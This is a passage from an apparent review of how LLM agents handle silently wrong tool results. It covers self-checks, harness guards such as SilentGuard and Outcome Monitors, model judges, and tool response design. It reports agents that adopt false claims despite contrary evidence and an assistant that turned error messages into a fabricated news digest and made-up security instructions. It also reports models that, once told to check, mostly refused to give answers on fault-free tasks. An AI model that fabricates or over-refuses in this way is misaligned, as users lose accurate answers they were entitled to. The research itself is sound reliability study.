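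| GPT-5.6-luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs in which the agent accepted the false message | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents accepted the false message in 17 of the 57 runs (30%) where they had seen evidence contradicting it. They accepted it in all 84 runs where they had not yet seen any, which brought the overall rate to 101 of 141 runs (72%). DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the message every time, but it never checked the reservation and so never saw that it was unchanged. Its results therefore don't show how it would have responded to that evidence.

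An injection test shows that a fault spread, but researchers can't show that the agent disregarded the truth unless they also record what the agent had seen by the time the fault spread. The same applies to the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which further searching could never reveal the correct answer.

Differences between the models could explain part of the gap between 30% and 100%. In a separate test with four of the models, however, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to look up the reservation again. Without the cue, agents saw the truth in time in none of the 115 runs, down from 54, and accepted the false message in all 115, up from 76.

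An agent can miss an error even when it can see the evidence. In another test, a reservation showed a return flight earlier than the outbound one. The agent could see both dates, but it relied on the wrong return date in all 149 runs.

Agents can still correct an error when the evidence arrives late. In 27 runs, agents saw the unchanged reservation only after accepting the false message, and in 26 of those they no longer stood by the message at the end. When the error was a wrong product option in a retail order, they no longer stood by it in 12 of 32 runs. Correcting a claim doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, so He and colleagues separately count preventing an error, revising a claim and repairing the consequences.

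### A news digest made from an error message

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that had been in daily use since March 2026. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, one of which used language models to find themes in the owner's notes each night. In one incident, the job sent its owner an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was no such crisis. Wu reconstructed how it happened:

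1. An invalid character in a note cut off a request to a language model, and the server replied with error 400.
2. The job's logging code wrote the error message to the same output channel as its results.
3. The calling program took everything on that channel as data and stored the error messages in a cache.
4. Another language model, asked to find themes in the cached text, turned the error messages into a story about a platform in trouble.
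5. The system sent the story to the owner as an ordinary digest.

The first failure was an explicit error. It became silent at the third step, when a program stored the error message as if it were a successful result. The language model then added a false explanation, so the digest was more misleading than the cached text. Sending log messages to a separate channel stopped the error from spreading and required changing only a few characters.

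In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as an unfinished task and gave made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

The system had 4,286 automated tests, but Wu estimates that people reading its output found about 70% of the silent failures. This estimate comes from one system with an attentive owner, and the study includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

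## Checks an agent can make for itself

An agent can stop a wrong result from spreading by testing it before using it. The table applies six such tests to the catalogue example, in which the institute has 30 human liver samples. "Yes" means the test would expose the fault. In the column for 23, part of the database responds too late, but only once. In the last column, the agent reserves five samples and the service replies "accepted" without storing the reservation.

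| Check | Ignored filter (120) | First page only (20) | Old copy (28) | Wider "liver" field (41) | Late database (23) | Lost reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the result is plausible | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Repeat the call | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ask for kidney instead of liver | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No | – |
| List the human samples and count those from the liver | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | – |
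| Consult a separately kept source | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Read back the stored record | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

### What each check compares

A plausibility check compares a result's sign, size, type or date with what the agent already knows, and needs no extra call. Sun and colleagues give the example of 120 × 131, which a person can tell is above 10,000 and ends in zero without working it out, so 15,723 must be wrong. In the catalogue, the check would catch a count of −30 or a collection date in the future. It catches none of the faults in the table, because all of those counts are possible.

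An agent can check a tool's output by repeating the call and comparing the two replies. This exposes a transient fault, but a persistent fault can return the same wrong answer twice and make it seem correct. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice on ToolMaze, success rose from 39.9% to 60.4% if the fault affected only the first call, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% if it affected every call. An agent may also clear a one-time fault by chance when it retries for another reason. To avoid counting this as careful checking, *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compares checking methods under the same limits on steps and routes.

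Repeating a write is riskier than repeating a lookup, even if the write only replaces a file. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes a tool that empties a file and writes the new text in separate steps. If an older, delayed write resumes after a newer one, the file can end up with the beginning of the old text and the end of the new.

An agent can change a query and check that the answer changes as expected. If a search for kidney samples also returns 120, the service is probably ignoring the tissue filter. Dip and colleagues swapped filter values on real services and caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. The test takes one call, but it can't detect an old copy of the data, because the filter still works normally. It also raises a false alarm if two tissues happen to have the same count. On live data, the total may change between the two calls, so an ignored filter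 returns two slightly different numbers and passes. This happened with four wrong answers in one of Dip and colleagues' experiments.

Recomputing by another route means getting the same quantity through different operations. Listing all 120 human samples and counting those from the liver avoids the broken tissue filter, but the agent must fetch and read 120 records instead of one number. If the service also cuts the list to 20 records, the agent must request every page. Both routes read the same data, so they give the same wrong count if the data is an old copy (28) or the "liver" field has been widened (41).

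An agent can read back a stored record and compare it with the one it meant to store, which takes one lookup. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) allows three outcomes for this check: the change is there, it isn't there, or the agent can't tell yet. The third is needed because some services take a while to show a change, and an agent that mistakes this delay for a failure may make the same reservation twice. The agent may also accept a half-finished change if it checks only part of the record.

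Agents often skip checks they could make themselves. *Soteria* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule about careful work in 21 of 43 tasks on a benchmark called Toolathlon. Most often it wrote files without looking at the folder first or reading the file afterwards. In one run, it made only two calls, one to fetch results and one to write them to a file. An agent that works this way has no way of knowing whether the file is correct, although it may be.

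### When two sources count as one

A second source helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose each source is wrong with probability $e$. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability $e^2$. If they read from the same database, and all the errors come from the database, both are wrong with probability $e$. When $e$ is 5%, both are wrong 0.25% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second. In the second case, the agent cannot use agreement between the sources to check whether the database is right.

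Most pairs of sources fall somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the probability of a fault that affects both sources, and $u$ the probability that a source goes wrong by itself when there is no shared fault. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = s + (1-s)\,u^2$$

If each source is still wrong 5% of the time and the shared fault occurs 1% of the time ($s$), then each source's own faults occur about 4% of the time ($u$), and both sources are wrong about 1.2% of the time. The shared fault accounts for only a fifth of each source's errors, but it makes a joint error almost five times as likely as it would be if the sources were fully independent. Independent sources also tend to make different errors, so they often disagree even when both are wrong, whereas two front ends to the same data give the same wrong number.

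In the catalogue example, the institute's website and its API probably share a database, so the website is a weak check on the API. A stock list that staff keep by hand at the freezer is a better second source, unless they copy it from the catalogue. A mismatch doesn't show which number is right. If the stock list has 30 liver samples and the catalogue has 41 because "liver" is defined differently in each, the agent has to find that out.

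A second model isn't an independent source if it reads the same tool output. In one test by Jeffries, models acting as verifiers accepted wrong answers about the archive in all 90 cases. When the tool's message included the facts it had left out, they rejected the wrong answers in all 90. The verifiers could evidently catch the errors, but the original message had misled them as it had misled the agent.

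### Instructions to be careful

The simplest way to make an agent check more is to tell it to. Sun and colleagues tried this with their broken calculator in 2024. One prompt added a disclaimer that the tool can be wrong and asked the model to verify its output. Another also gave a confidence score for the output. A third listed what to check: the sign, the size, the last digit and then all the digits. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models reasoned before answering:

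| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The disclaimer alone produced most of the improvement, even though the other two prompts had an unfair advantage. Sun and colleagues calculated the confidence score from the distance between the wrong output and the correct answer, which a real tool wouldn't have. Their checklist named the same kinds of error that they had introduced. The warnings also caused GPT-3.5 and Command-R to reject many correct outputs when the models only had to accept or reject them.

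Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six newer models that called the tools themselves. "Compare" told the agent to compare the main claim in a result with its own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to follow up any conflict with a different query or check rather than repeat the first one. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting claims to the user. The table gives the models' accuracy when the tool was right and their adoption rate when it was wrong.

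| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

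Yang and colleagues recommend "verify" as the best compromise, because it reduced adoption with all three tools without lowering accuracy when the tool was right. The gains are modest, and those in search are smaller than they appear in the table, because the instructions changed which questions the agents searched for. On matched questions, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points and "verify" by 4.0.

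The effects varied widely between models. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong numbers from code from 60.4% to 31.3%, but did not help Gemma 4 31B. The drop in average search accuracy with "compare" came almost entirely from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than one percentage point. The instruction to question the tool seems to have led Qwen3-30B to stop searching in many runs. In the runs with planted answers, the share in which it received one fell from 90% to 49%.

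The experiment probably understates how much a follow-up can help, because further searches led to the same planted answer and the sub-agent returned the same summary every time. Even an agent that followed the instruction perfectly had to rely on its own knowledge.

### Why a checklist fails on a plausible count

The gains from such prompts seem to conflict with the results of Dip and colleagues. With a checklist in the prompt, 72.3% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% without it. The checklist covered missing fields, agreement with the request, implausible values and contradictions. A more direct warning, which also let the agent answer that the count couldn't be determined, left 73.3% wrong. Kraishan's instruction to check every result made no difference either.

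A checklist helps only if the agent has an independent expectation to compare the result with. The models in Sun and colleagues' study could work out the equations themselves. The warning in ToolMaze helped some models because the faults there, such as a negative price, contradicted common sense. But an agent that asks how many of 400 invented records match two conditions has no idea what the number should be.

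Bayes' rule makes this precise. After seeing a result, the odds that it is wrong are

$$\text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{this result} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{this result} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

A correct tool never returns a negative price, so the denominator is zero and the agent can be certain of a fault. If an agent knows nothing about the samples, a count of 120 may seem about as likely with a fault as without one. The fraction is then close to 1, and the odds of a fault barely change, however carefully the agent reads the number.

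Yang and colleagues found the same pattern within one experiment. The "compare" instruction lowered the adoption of false claims about nineteenth-century novels, which the models knew something about, from 33.0% to 11.4%. For papers published after the models' training, the same instruction lowered adoption only from 58.2% to 54.1%, and with "verify" it was 58.3%.

Kraishan suggests another reason for the conflict with Sun and colleagues. Sun's models were shown a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task. This difference may well contribute, but it can't explain the results of Dip and colleagues, whose tasks usually took only about two tool calls.

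Agents don't always need a reminder to check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working at a computer's command line tested their finished solutions in 99.5% of cases. When a test indicated an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but the tests missed many errors. The agents repaired only 49.4% of the wrong solutions that their tests caught. Most of these errors were the agents' own mistakes rather than tool faults, but the results also show that checking achieves little if the check misses the error.

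### Labels, training and steering

If an agent doesn't know what result to expect, the tool might supply some evidence of whether its output is reliable. Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results with a source or a reliability rating. The labels had no clear effect on their own. When the prompt also told agents to consider them, adoption was 70.3% with the label "low", 74.9% with "high" and 75.4% without a label. Adoption differed little by source, at 72.4% for results labelled Wikipedia and 71.1% for those labelled X. Yang and colleagues labelled only wrong results, so the experiment didn't measure how many correct results a "low" label would lead agents to reject.

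They also tried to train three open models to resist wrong search results. One method trained the models to imitate 258 successful runs, including 64 in which an agent had resisted a wrong result. A second used pairs of responses to the same wrong result and trained the models to prefer the one that resisted it. A third rewarded correct answers, whether or not the tool was right. Each cell gives the change in accuracy when search results were correct, then the change in how often the models adopted wrong ones, both in percentage points.

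| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reward | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Only preference training reduced adoption in all three models, and the reduction was small. A fourth method, in which Gemma 4 12B learned from another model's predictions, lowered its accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% and slightly increased adoption. All of these were small training runs, so more data might give better results.

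The models may already contain some of the missing information. For the code tool, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifier almost perfectly distinguished runs in which the model had accepted a correct result from runs in which it had accepted a wrong one, with scores from 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance.

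Activation steering adds this difference to the model's activations while it works. This can evidently make a model repeat fewer wrong numbers without helping it find the right ones. On 100 calculations, a small amount of steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its correct answers despite wrong tool results from 23% to 29%. The model still answered everything correctly when the tool was right. With four times as much steering, adoption fell to 3%, but the model got only 10% right with a working tool. In Gemma 4 31B, even the small amount reduced correct answers despite wrong tool results from 17% to 7%.

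### When a check is worth its price

The value of a check depends on how often the tool is wrong and what a wrong answer would cost. Let $q$ be the share of results that are wrong, $d$ the share of those that the check catches, and $L$ the loss avoided each time it catches one. Let $k$ be the price of the check, $f$ the share of correct results that it wrongly flags, and $A$ the cost of a false alarm. The check is worth making if

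$$q\,d\,L > k + (1-q)\,f\,A$$

Suppose that a check costs 5 cents, catches 90% of wrong results and flags 5% of correct ones, and that each false alarm takes up $20 of somebody's time. These are the fault rates above which it would pay for itself:

| Use of the count | Loss avoided | Break-even fault rate | Same, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a $40 kit for each sample | $3,600 | 0.03% | 0.0015% |
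| A rough figure in an email | $10 | 10.5% | 0.56% |

The check is worthwhile before the order even if the catalogue is wrong only once in 3,000 calls. It usually isn't worthwhile for the email, mainly because of false alarms rather than the price of the call. If 1% of results are wrong, only about 15% of the check's alarms would be real, so people may start to ignore them.

Dip and colleagues measured this trade-off by telling agents to run the count test themselves, or else answer that the count couldn't be determined. Across seven open models, wrong answers under faults fell from 74.0% to 56.2%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 84.9% to 76.6%. A run with a fault took 5.0 tool calls instead of 2.0, and 33 seconds instead of 9.

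Three versions of GPT-5.6 followed the instruction much more strictly. Their wrong answers under faults fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but their correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to give a number. At these rates, they would lose about three correct answers for every wrong one they avoided if one task in four had a fault, and more than 100 if one task in 100 did.

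More thorough checking can take far more computation. *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks the work of computer-using agents, makes tens of tool and model calls for each run it examines. Its developers consider it better suited to selecting training data than to interactive use, where a user is waiting.

The benefit also depends on what the agent can do after rejecting a result. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues found that warning agents about unreliable tools helped only slightly. They also tried accepting a result only if repeated queries gave consistent replies, which seemed to help most when the agent could answer well without the tool. An agent that rejects a count from a private catalogue needs another way to get the data, or has to say it doesn't know.

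## Checks enforced by the software around the agent

Because tool results pass through the harness, it can run checks itself instead of relying on the agent. When a result fails a check, the harness has three options. Suppose the catalogue has ignored the tissue filter and returned a count of 120:

| Action | What the agent receives | If the count is wrong | If the check raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
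| Release | The count | The agent will probably report it | No harm |
| Warn | The count and a note that it failed a check | The outcome depends on how the agent responds to the note | Usually little harm |
| Withhold | Only the note | The agent can't report the count | The user loses a correct answer |

Withholding is safe only if the check is reliable, and a warning helps only if the agent acts on it. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a harness that uses all three actions, and compared it with simpler designs.

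### The count identity

Every human sample in the catalogue either comes from the liver or doesn't, so the counts should satisfy

$$N(\text{human, liver}) + N(\text{human, not liver}) = N(\text{human})$$

When the agent requests the first count, SilentGuard sends the other two queries itself and compares the numbers. Here is how this test, the count identity, would deal with the faults in the catalogue example:

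| Fault | Liver | Not liver | All human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 120 | Passes |
| The service ignores the tissue filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails, because the sum is 240 |
| The service counts only the first page | 20 | 20 | 20 | Fails |
| Part of the database responds too late, once | 23 | 90 | 120 | Fails, then passes when repeated |
| The service searches an old copy | 28 | 90 | 118 | Passes, although 28 is out of date |
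| The owners have widened the "liver" field | 41 | 79 | 120 | Passes |

The harness repeats the test for each condition in the query, which takes two extra queries per condition. For a query about human liver samples, it would also check that the human and non-human liver samples add up to all liver samples. An early version tested only the last condition, so it missed ignored filters elsewhere in the query.

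A failed test shows that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but not which one. If a service can't process the word "not", its count of 30 may be right and still fail the test.

Missing data can also break the identity. If ten human samples have no recorded tissue, a correct service might report 30 from the liver and 80 from elsewhere, which is ten short of the total. The same problem arises in database testing, where a condition can be true, false or null (unknown). It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021) describes how Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su split queries into parts and compared the combined results with those of the original query. They found 175 bugs in widely used database systems, 77 of them logic bugs. SilentGuard leaves out the null case, so its test suits only fields that are always filled in. The identity held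 on all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues sent to live services, but that is a small sample.

### From a failed check to an action

The count identity is one of SilentGuard's exact checks, which a correct service should always pass. Another compares the parameters in a request with the service's published list and rejects unknown ones before the call runs. A third tests whether every record in a list meets the requested conditions. In a set of 84 operations from the documentation of 13 public services, the parameter check applied to all 84 and at least one other exact check applied to 61.

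Learned checks test replies against patterns that held in earlier, fault-free replies, such as prices always being positive. They can raise false alarms, because a correct reply may be the first to break a pattern.

SilentGuard combines the checks like this:

1. If a result passes every check, the harness releases it unchanged.
2. If it fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if that passes.
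3. If the new result fails an exact check, the harness removes the number and tells the agent to try a different query or say that the count can't be determined. If it fails only a learned check, the harness leaves the result visible and adds a warning.
4. When the agent gives a count as its answer, the harness accepts it only if it passed the check. The count must also come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run, so a checked count of all human samples can't stand in for the liver samples. After rejecting two answers, the harness itself replies that the count can't be determined.

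For a learned check that held on $n$ fault-free examples, SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate as

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The software withholds a result only if a learned check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%, which requires 98 examples. For a pattern seen in four replies, the estimated rate is 17%. The learned checks in the experiments had at most 52 examples each, so they only produced warnings.

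### Warnings compared with withholding

Dip and colleagues tested these actions on their benchmark of catalogue counts, using 36 tasks and six kinds of persistent fault. These are the percentages of wrong answers when the service had a fault:

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning, and permission not to answer | Number withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
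| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

After a warning, the open models' stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 on fault-free tasks, but they usually reported the count anyway. Of the wrong answers, 40% mentioned the warning. The benchmark still counts those answers as wrong, although a user who reads the caveat is better off than one who gets only the number.

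Explicit permission to say that the count couldn't be determined helped much more, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across the open models. Permission without a failed check had made almost no difference, so the agents needed both a reason to doubt the number and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

Withholding counts that failed the check left at most 4% of answers wrong for any model, partly because the harness takes over after two rejected answers and partly because the agent can't see the failed count. When the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, the open models got 8.8% of answers wrong instead of 1.7%. About half of those errors came from agents that kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported a count that didn't answer the question.

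For the three GPT-5.6 models, warnings also lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, or to 78.7% when the models were allowed not to answer. With SilentGuard, accuracy was 98.1%. The study doesn't explain why warnings lowered accuracy, and the logs are not public because the tests ran on an internal platform at Genentech, a biotechnology company.

### A second model as judge

A harness can also ask another model whether a result is trustworthy. Dip and colleagues gave this job to gpt-oss-120b and varied what it could see and what its verdict did. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers under faults:

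| What the judge saw | Verdict passed to the agent as advice | Harness blocked suspect results |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the query and the reply | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| The same, plus the counts from the extra queries | 71.2 | 6.1 |

With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. When its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this with RITE's State Checker, which made agents look for errors more often but improved their success rates much less.

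Without the extra counts, blocking achieved almost nothing because the judge had no evidence of a fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agentic Executions Fail* that even a full record of the run may not help. They gave five models records of runs, each with one of ten injected faults, and asked them to rank the likely faults. When the fault was a corrupted tool output, each model included it in its top three guesses in at most 5 of 25 cases. Adding the record of a fault-free run on the same input made the models slightly worse at identifying corrupted outputs, although it helped with some other faults, such as slow tools.

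### Results on real services

Dip and colleagues also tested SilentGuard on nine of the public services from their audit, using documentation with one wrong filter name. Without a check, the open models answered 89.8% of the questions incorrectly. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. For the GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

The count identity did not contribute to this improvement, since the parameter check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong. When the check rejects a misnamed filter, it also lists the names the service accepts, so the agent can correct the query. In the catalogue benchmark, the fault affected every query, so the agent usually could not get the right count.

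Most of the remaining errors involved services such as NCBI and arXiv, where filters are part of the search text, so the parameter check can't detect them. Dip and colleagues later reran the final queries behind 60 wrong answers and found that the count identity would have caught only eight. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the user's two conditions, and in the remaining 38 it had written a different query whose counts added up. The harness can't test whether a query matches the user's question, only whether the service answered that query.

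A wrong date format was harder to recover from than a wrong name. When the documentation gave iNaturalist's dates in the wrong format, agents answered 97.1% of questions incorrectly without a check and 20.0% with SilentGuard. But only 2.9% of the answers with SilentGuard were correct, because the agents mostly said they couldn't determine the count.

### The price of withholding

When a fault affects every query, SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. On the catalogue tasks with a fault, 95.8% of runs ended without a count. The share of correct answers also fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the harness withheld some counts that happened to be right.

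The overall effect depends on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues combined their results for tasks with and without faults to estimate what would happen at different fault rates. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without a check, agents would answer 90%, and 24.6% of the answers would be wrong. Out of 100 tasks, this means roughly:

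| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |
| Automatic repair | 77 | 3 | 20 |

SilentGuard prevents about 20 wrong answers but also loses about three correct ones. With automatic repair, the harness recounts the samples using a different method and returns the new count if it passes a check. Automatic repair looks better than withholding here, but its designers knew which faults it would face.

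To test the harness on unfamiliar faults, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds after finalizing the design, then ran 216 counts through it without a model. With withholding turned on, the harness released 53 wrong counts, compared with 132 without a check, and all 53 had passed the count identity. With automatic repair, it released 102 wrong counts. It labelled 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, which would have given a user even less reason to doubt them.

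Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose that a correct answer is worth one point, no answer is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. Let $C$ and $W$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers. If the alternative gives more of both, withholding scores higher when

$$\lambda > \frac{C_{\text{alternative}} - C_{\text{withholding}}}{W_{\text{alternative}} - W_{\text{withholding}}}$$

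The table gives this break-even cost for tasks with a fault, with correct answers before wrong ones in each pair of percentages.

| Task and faults | Alternative | Results of alternative | Results of withholding | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, original faults | No check | 16.4, 74.0 | 2.4, 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Counts, original faults | Automatic repair | 57.3, 3.0 | 2.4, 1.7 | 43.6 |
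| Counts, new faults | No check | 38.9, 61.1 | 19.0, 24.5 | 0.5 |
| Counts, new faults | Automatic repair | 36.6, 47.2 | 19.0, 24.5 | 0.8 |
| Lists of records, new faults | No check | 56.7, 37.8 | 7.1, 11.5 | 1.9 |

For counts, withholding is better than having no check even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a correct one does good. For lists, the harm has to be almost twice the good. Repair is far better than withholding on faults its designers planned for, unless wrong answers are extremely harmful, but it is not clearly better on new faults.

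SilentGuard also increased the time for a run with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and almost tripled token use, partly because the agent made further attempts. It needed no calls to a second model, unlike the judge, whose runs took 47.2 seconds.

### Rules learned from fault-free runs

Outcome Monitors, the system by Panthi and Abdelfattah that raised task completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1%, never withholds a result. It learns rules from replies in 400 fault-free runs and attaches an advisory notice when a new reply breaks one. A rule must have held in every reply the program learned from, but a few replies are enough:

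| Rule | Replies needed | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats part of the request | 2 | The flight number differs from the one requested |
| A number is always positive | 3 | A price is −$50 |
| A field has only a few possible values | 4 | A currency that no earlier reply contained |
| Two numbers have a fixed linear relation | 4 | A subtotal doesn't fit the number of items |

Other rules cover missing fields, data types and the order of certain dates. Panthi and Abdelfattah drew the rules from one set of tasks and tested them on another. On the harder ToolMaze tasks, the rules flagged 79.6% of results with a silent fault and 1.39% of correct ones.

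On the catalogue benchmark, however, Dip and colleagues found that 72.2% of answers were wrong with Outcome Monitors, compared with 74.0% without any check. The rules fired in only 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. A plausible count such as 120 breaks none of the rules. Letting the harness block flagged results didn't help either (70.9% wrong), because the rules flagged so few.

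The two studies are compatible. ToolMaze's faults were meant to violate common sense, and Dip and colleagues also saw a benefit there. With Outcome Monitors, their seven open models completed 30.5% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 23.2% with a checklist. Many ToolMaze tasks also have substitute tools, and after 48.6% of the notices in the main experiment, the agent next called a substitute that the notice had listed. The catalogue benchmark has no substitute for the faulty service.

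Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested their rules on faults based on the production incidents that Wu documented. The person who wrote these faults hadn't seen the rules. Detection fell to about 46%. For one of the two models tested, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in text. They caught none of the truncated replies for either model. The notices didn't improve task completion, though agents already completed about two thirds of these tasks despite the fault.

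Even an advisory notice can do harm. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. The monitor's benefit in ordinary use therefore depends on how often faults occur. The rules flagged 0.80% of recorded replies from 427 real tools, including one marked as successful that contained only an error message about an invalid airport code. The true fault rate could be lower, because Panthi and Abdelfattah didn't check every flagged reply, or higher if the rules missed some faults.

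### Checks on the final answer

A harness can also wait until the agent has finished and compare its answer with everything the tools returned. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* does this mainly with ordinary code:

1. It looks for values in the answer. If there are none to check, it asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, it recalculates the figure from the retrieved rows and objects if the two differ.
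3. It objects if none of the answer's main values appears in any tool output, unless the second step has confirmed the figure.
4. If the answer passes, a language model checks whether it addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

If a code check flags an answer, the agent may revise it once. These checks replaced an earlier design in which a model judged whether the answer was made up. That model flagged 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so it was little better than chance at telling them apart.

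The monitor also includes a supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviews the run after each step once an error has appeared. It can send the agent instructions, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. The monitor makes an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, mostly for these reviews, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself.

With the full monitor, false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a fault, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the final check for a changed question, 13.4% of these runs gave false answers and 54.7% gave correct ones. The two Llama models improved most. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer false answers but also 5.7 percentage points fewer correct ones. The supervisor was a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may come from its advice rather than from the code checks.

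The monitor helped much less with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs it never acted, because an incomplete result contains no error to trigger the supervisor. The code checks can't detect the missing data. When an agent adds up half of the revenue table and reports $32,000, recalculating from the same rows also gives $32,000. In the catalogue example, recounting the first page would confirm the wrong count of 20.

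A final check can also rely entirely on a language model. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested such a verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* on simulated customer service tasks, where most failures were not tool faults. The verifier read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and it cost less than a cent per task.

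Zhang and colleagues decide whether such a check is worthwhile by adding the value of extra successes to the losses avoided by rejecting wrong results, then subtracting the cost of running the model. This calculation overstates the verifier's value because it counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier rejects it. The verifier also runs after the agent has finished, so refunds and cancellations made along the way may remain in place even if it rejects the result.

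## Tool interfaces that show freshness, completeness and provenance

SilentGuard sends extra queries to find out whether a service applied a filter. The service could instead include that information in its reply. If the reply also included the date of the data and the number of matches, an agent could find several other faults by reading it.

Suppose a user wants a list of the institute's human liver samples with their weights. The catalogue holds 30, but the service searches last week's copy, which has 28, and sends only the first page of 20. A bare response might begin like this:

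```json
{"samples": [{"id": "H-014", "weight": 250}, {"id": "H-022", "weight": 0}, ...]}
```

Nothing in it points to either fault. A more informative version of the same response would be:

```json
{
  "samples": [{"id": "H-014", "weight_mg": 250}, {"id": "H-022", "weight_mg": null}, ...],
  "returned": 20,
  "total": 28,
  "next_cursor": "page-2",
  "filters_applied": {"species": "human", "tissue": "liver"},
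  "data_from": "2026-11-28",
  "next_update": "2026-12-05",
  "definitions_version": 3,
  "source": "weekly copy of the catalogue"
}
```

| Field | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| `returned` and `total` | A list that stops after the first page |
| `next_cursor` | None, but the agent can use it to fetch the rest |
| `filters_applied` | An ignored filter, because `tissue` would be missing |
| `data_from` | An old copy |
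| `next_update` | An earlier result that the agent reuses after the copy has changed |
| `definitions_version` | The wider "liver" field, if the agent's documentation describes version 2 |
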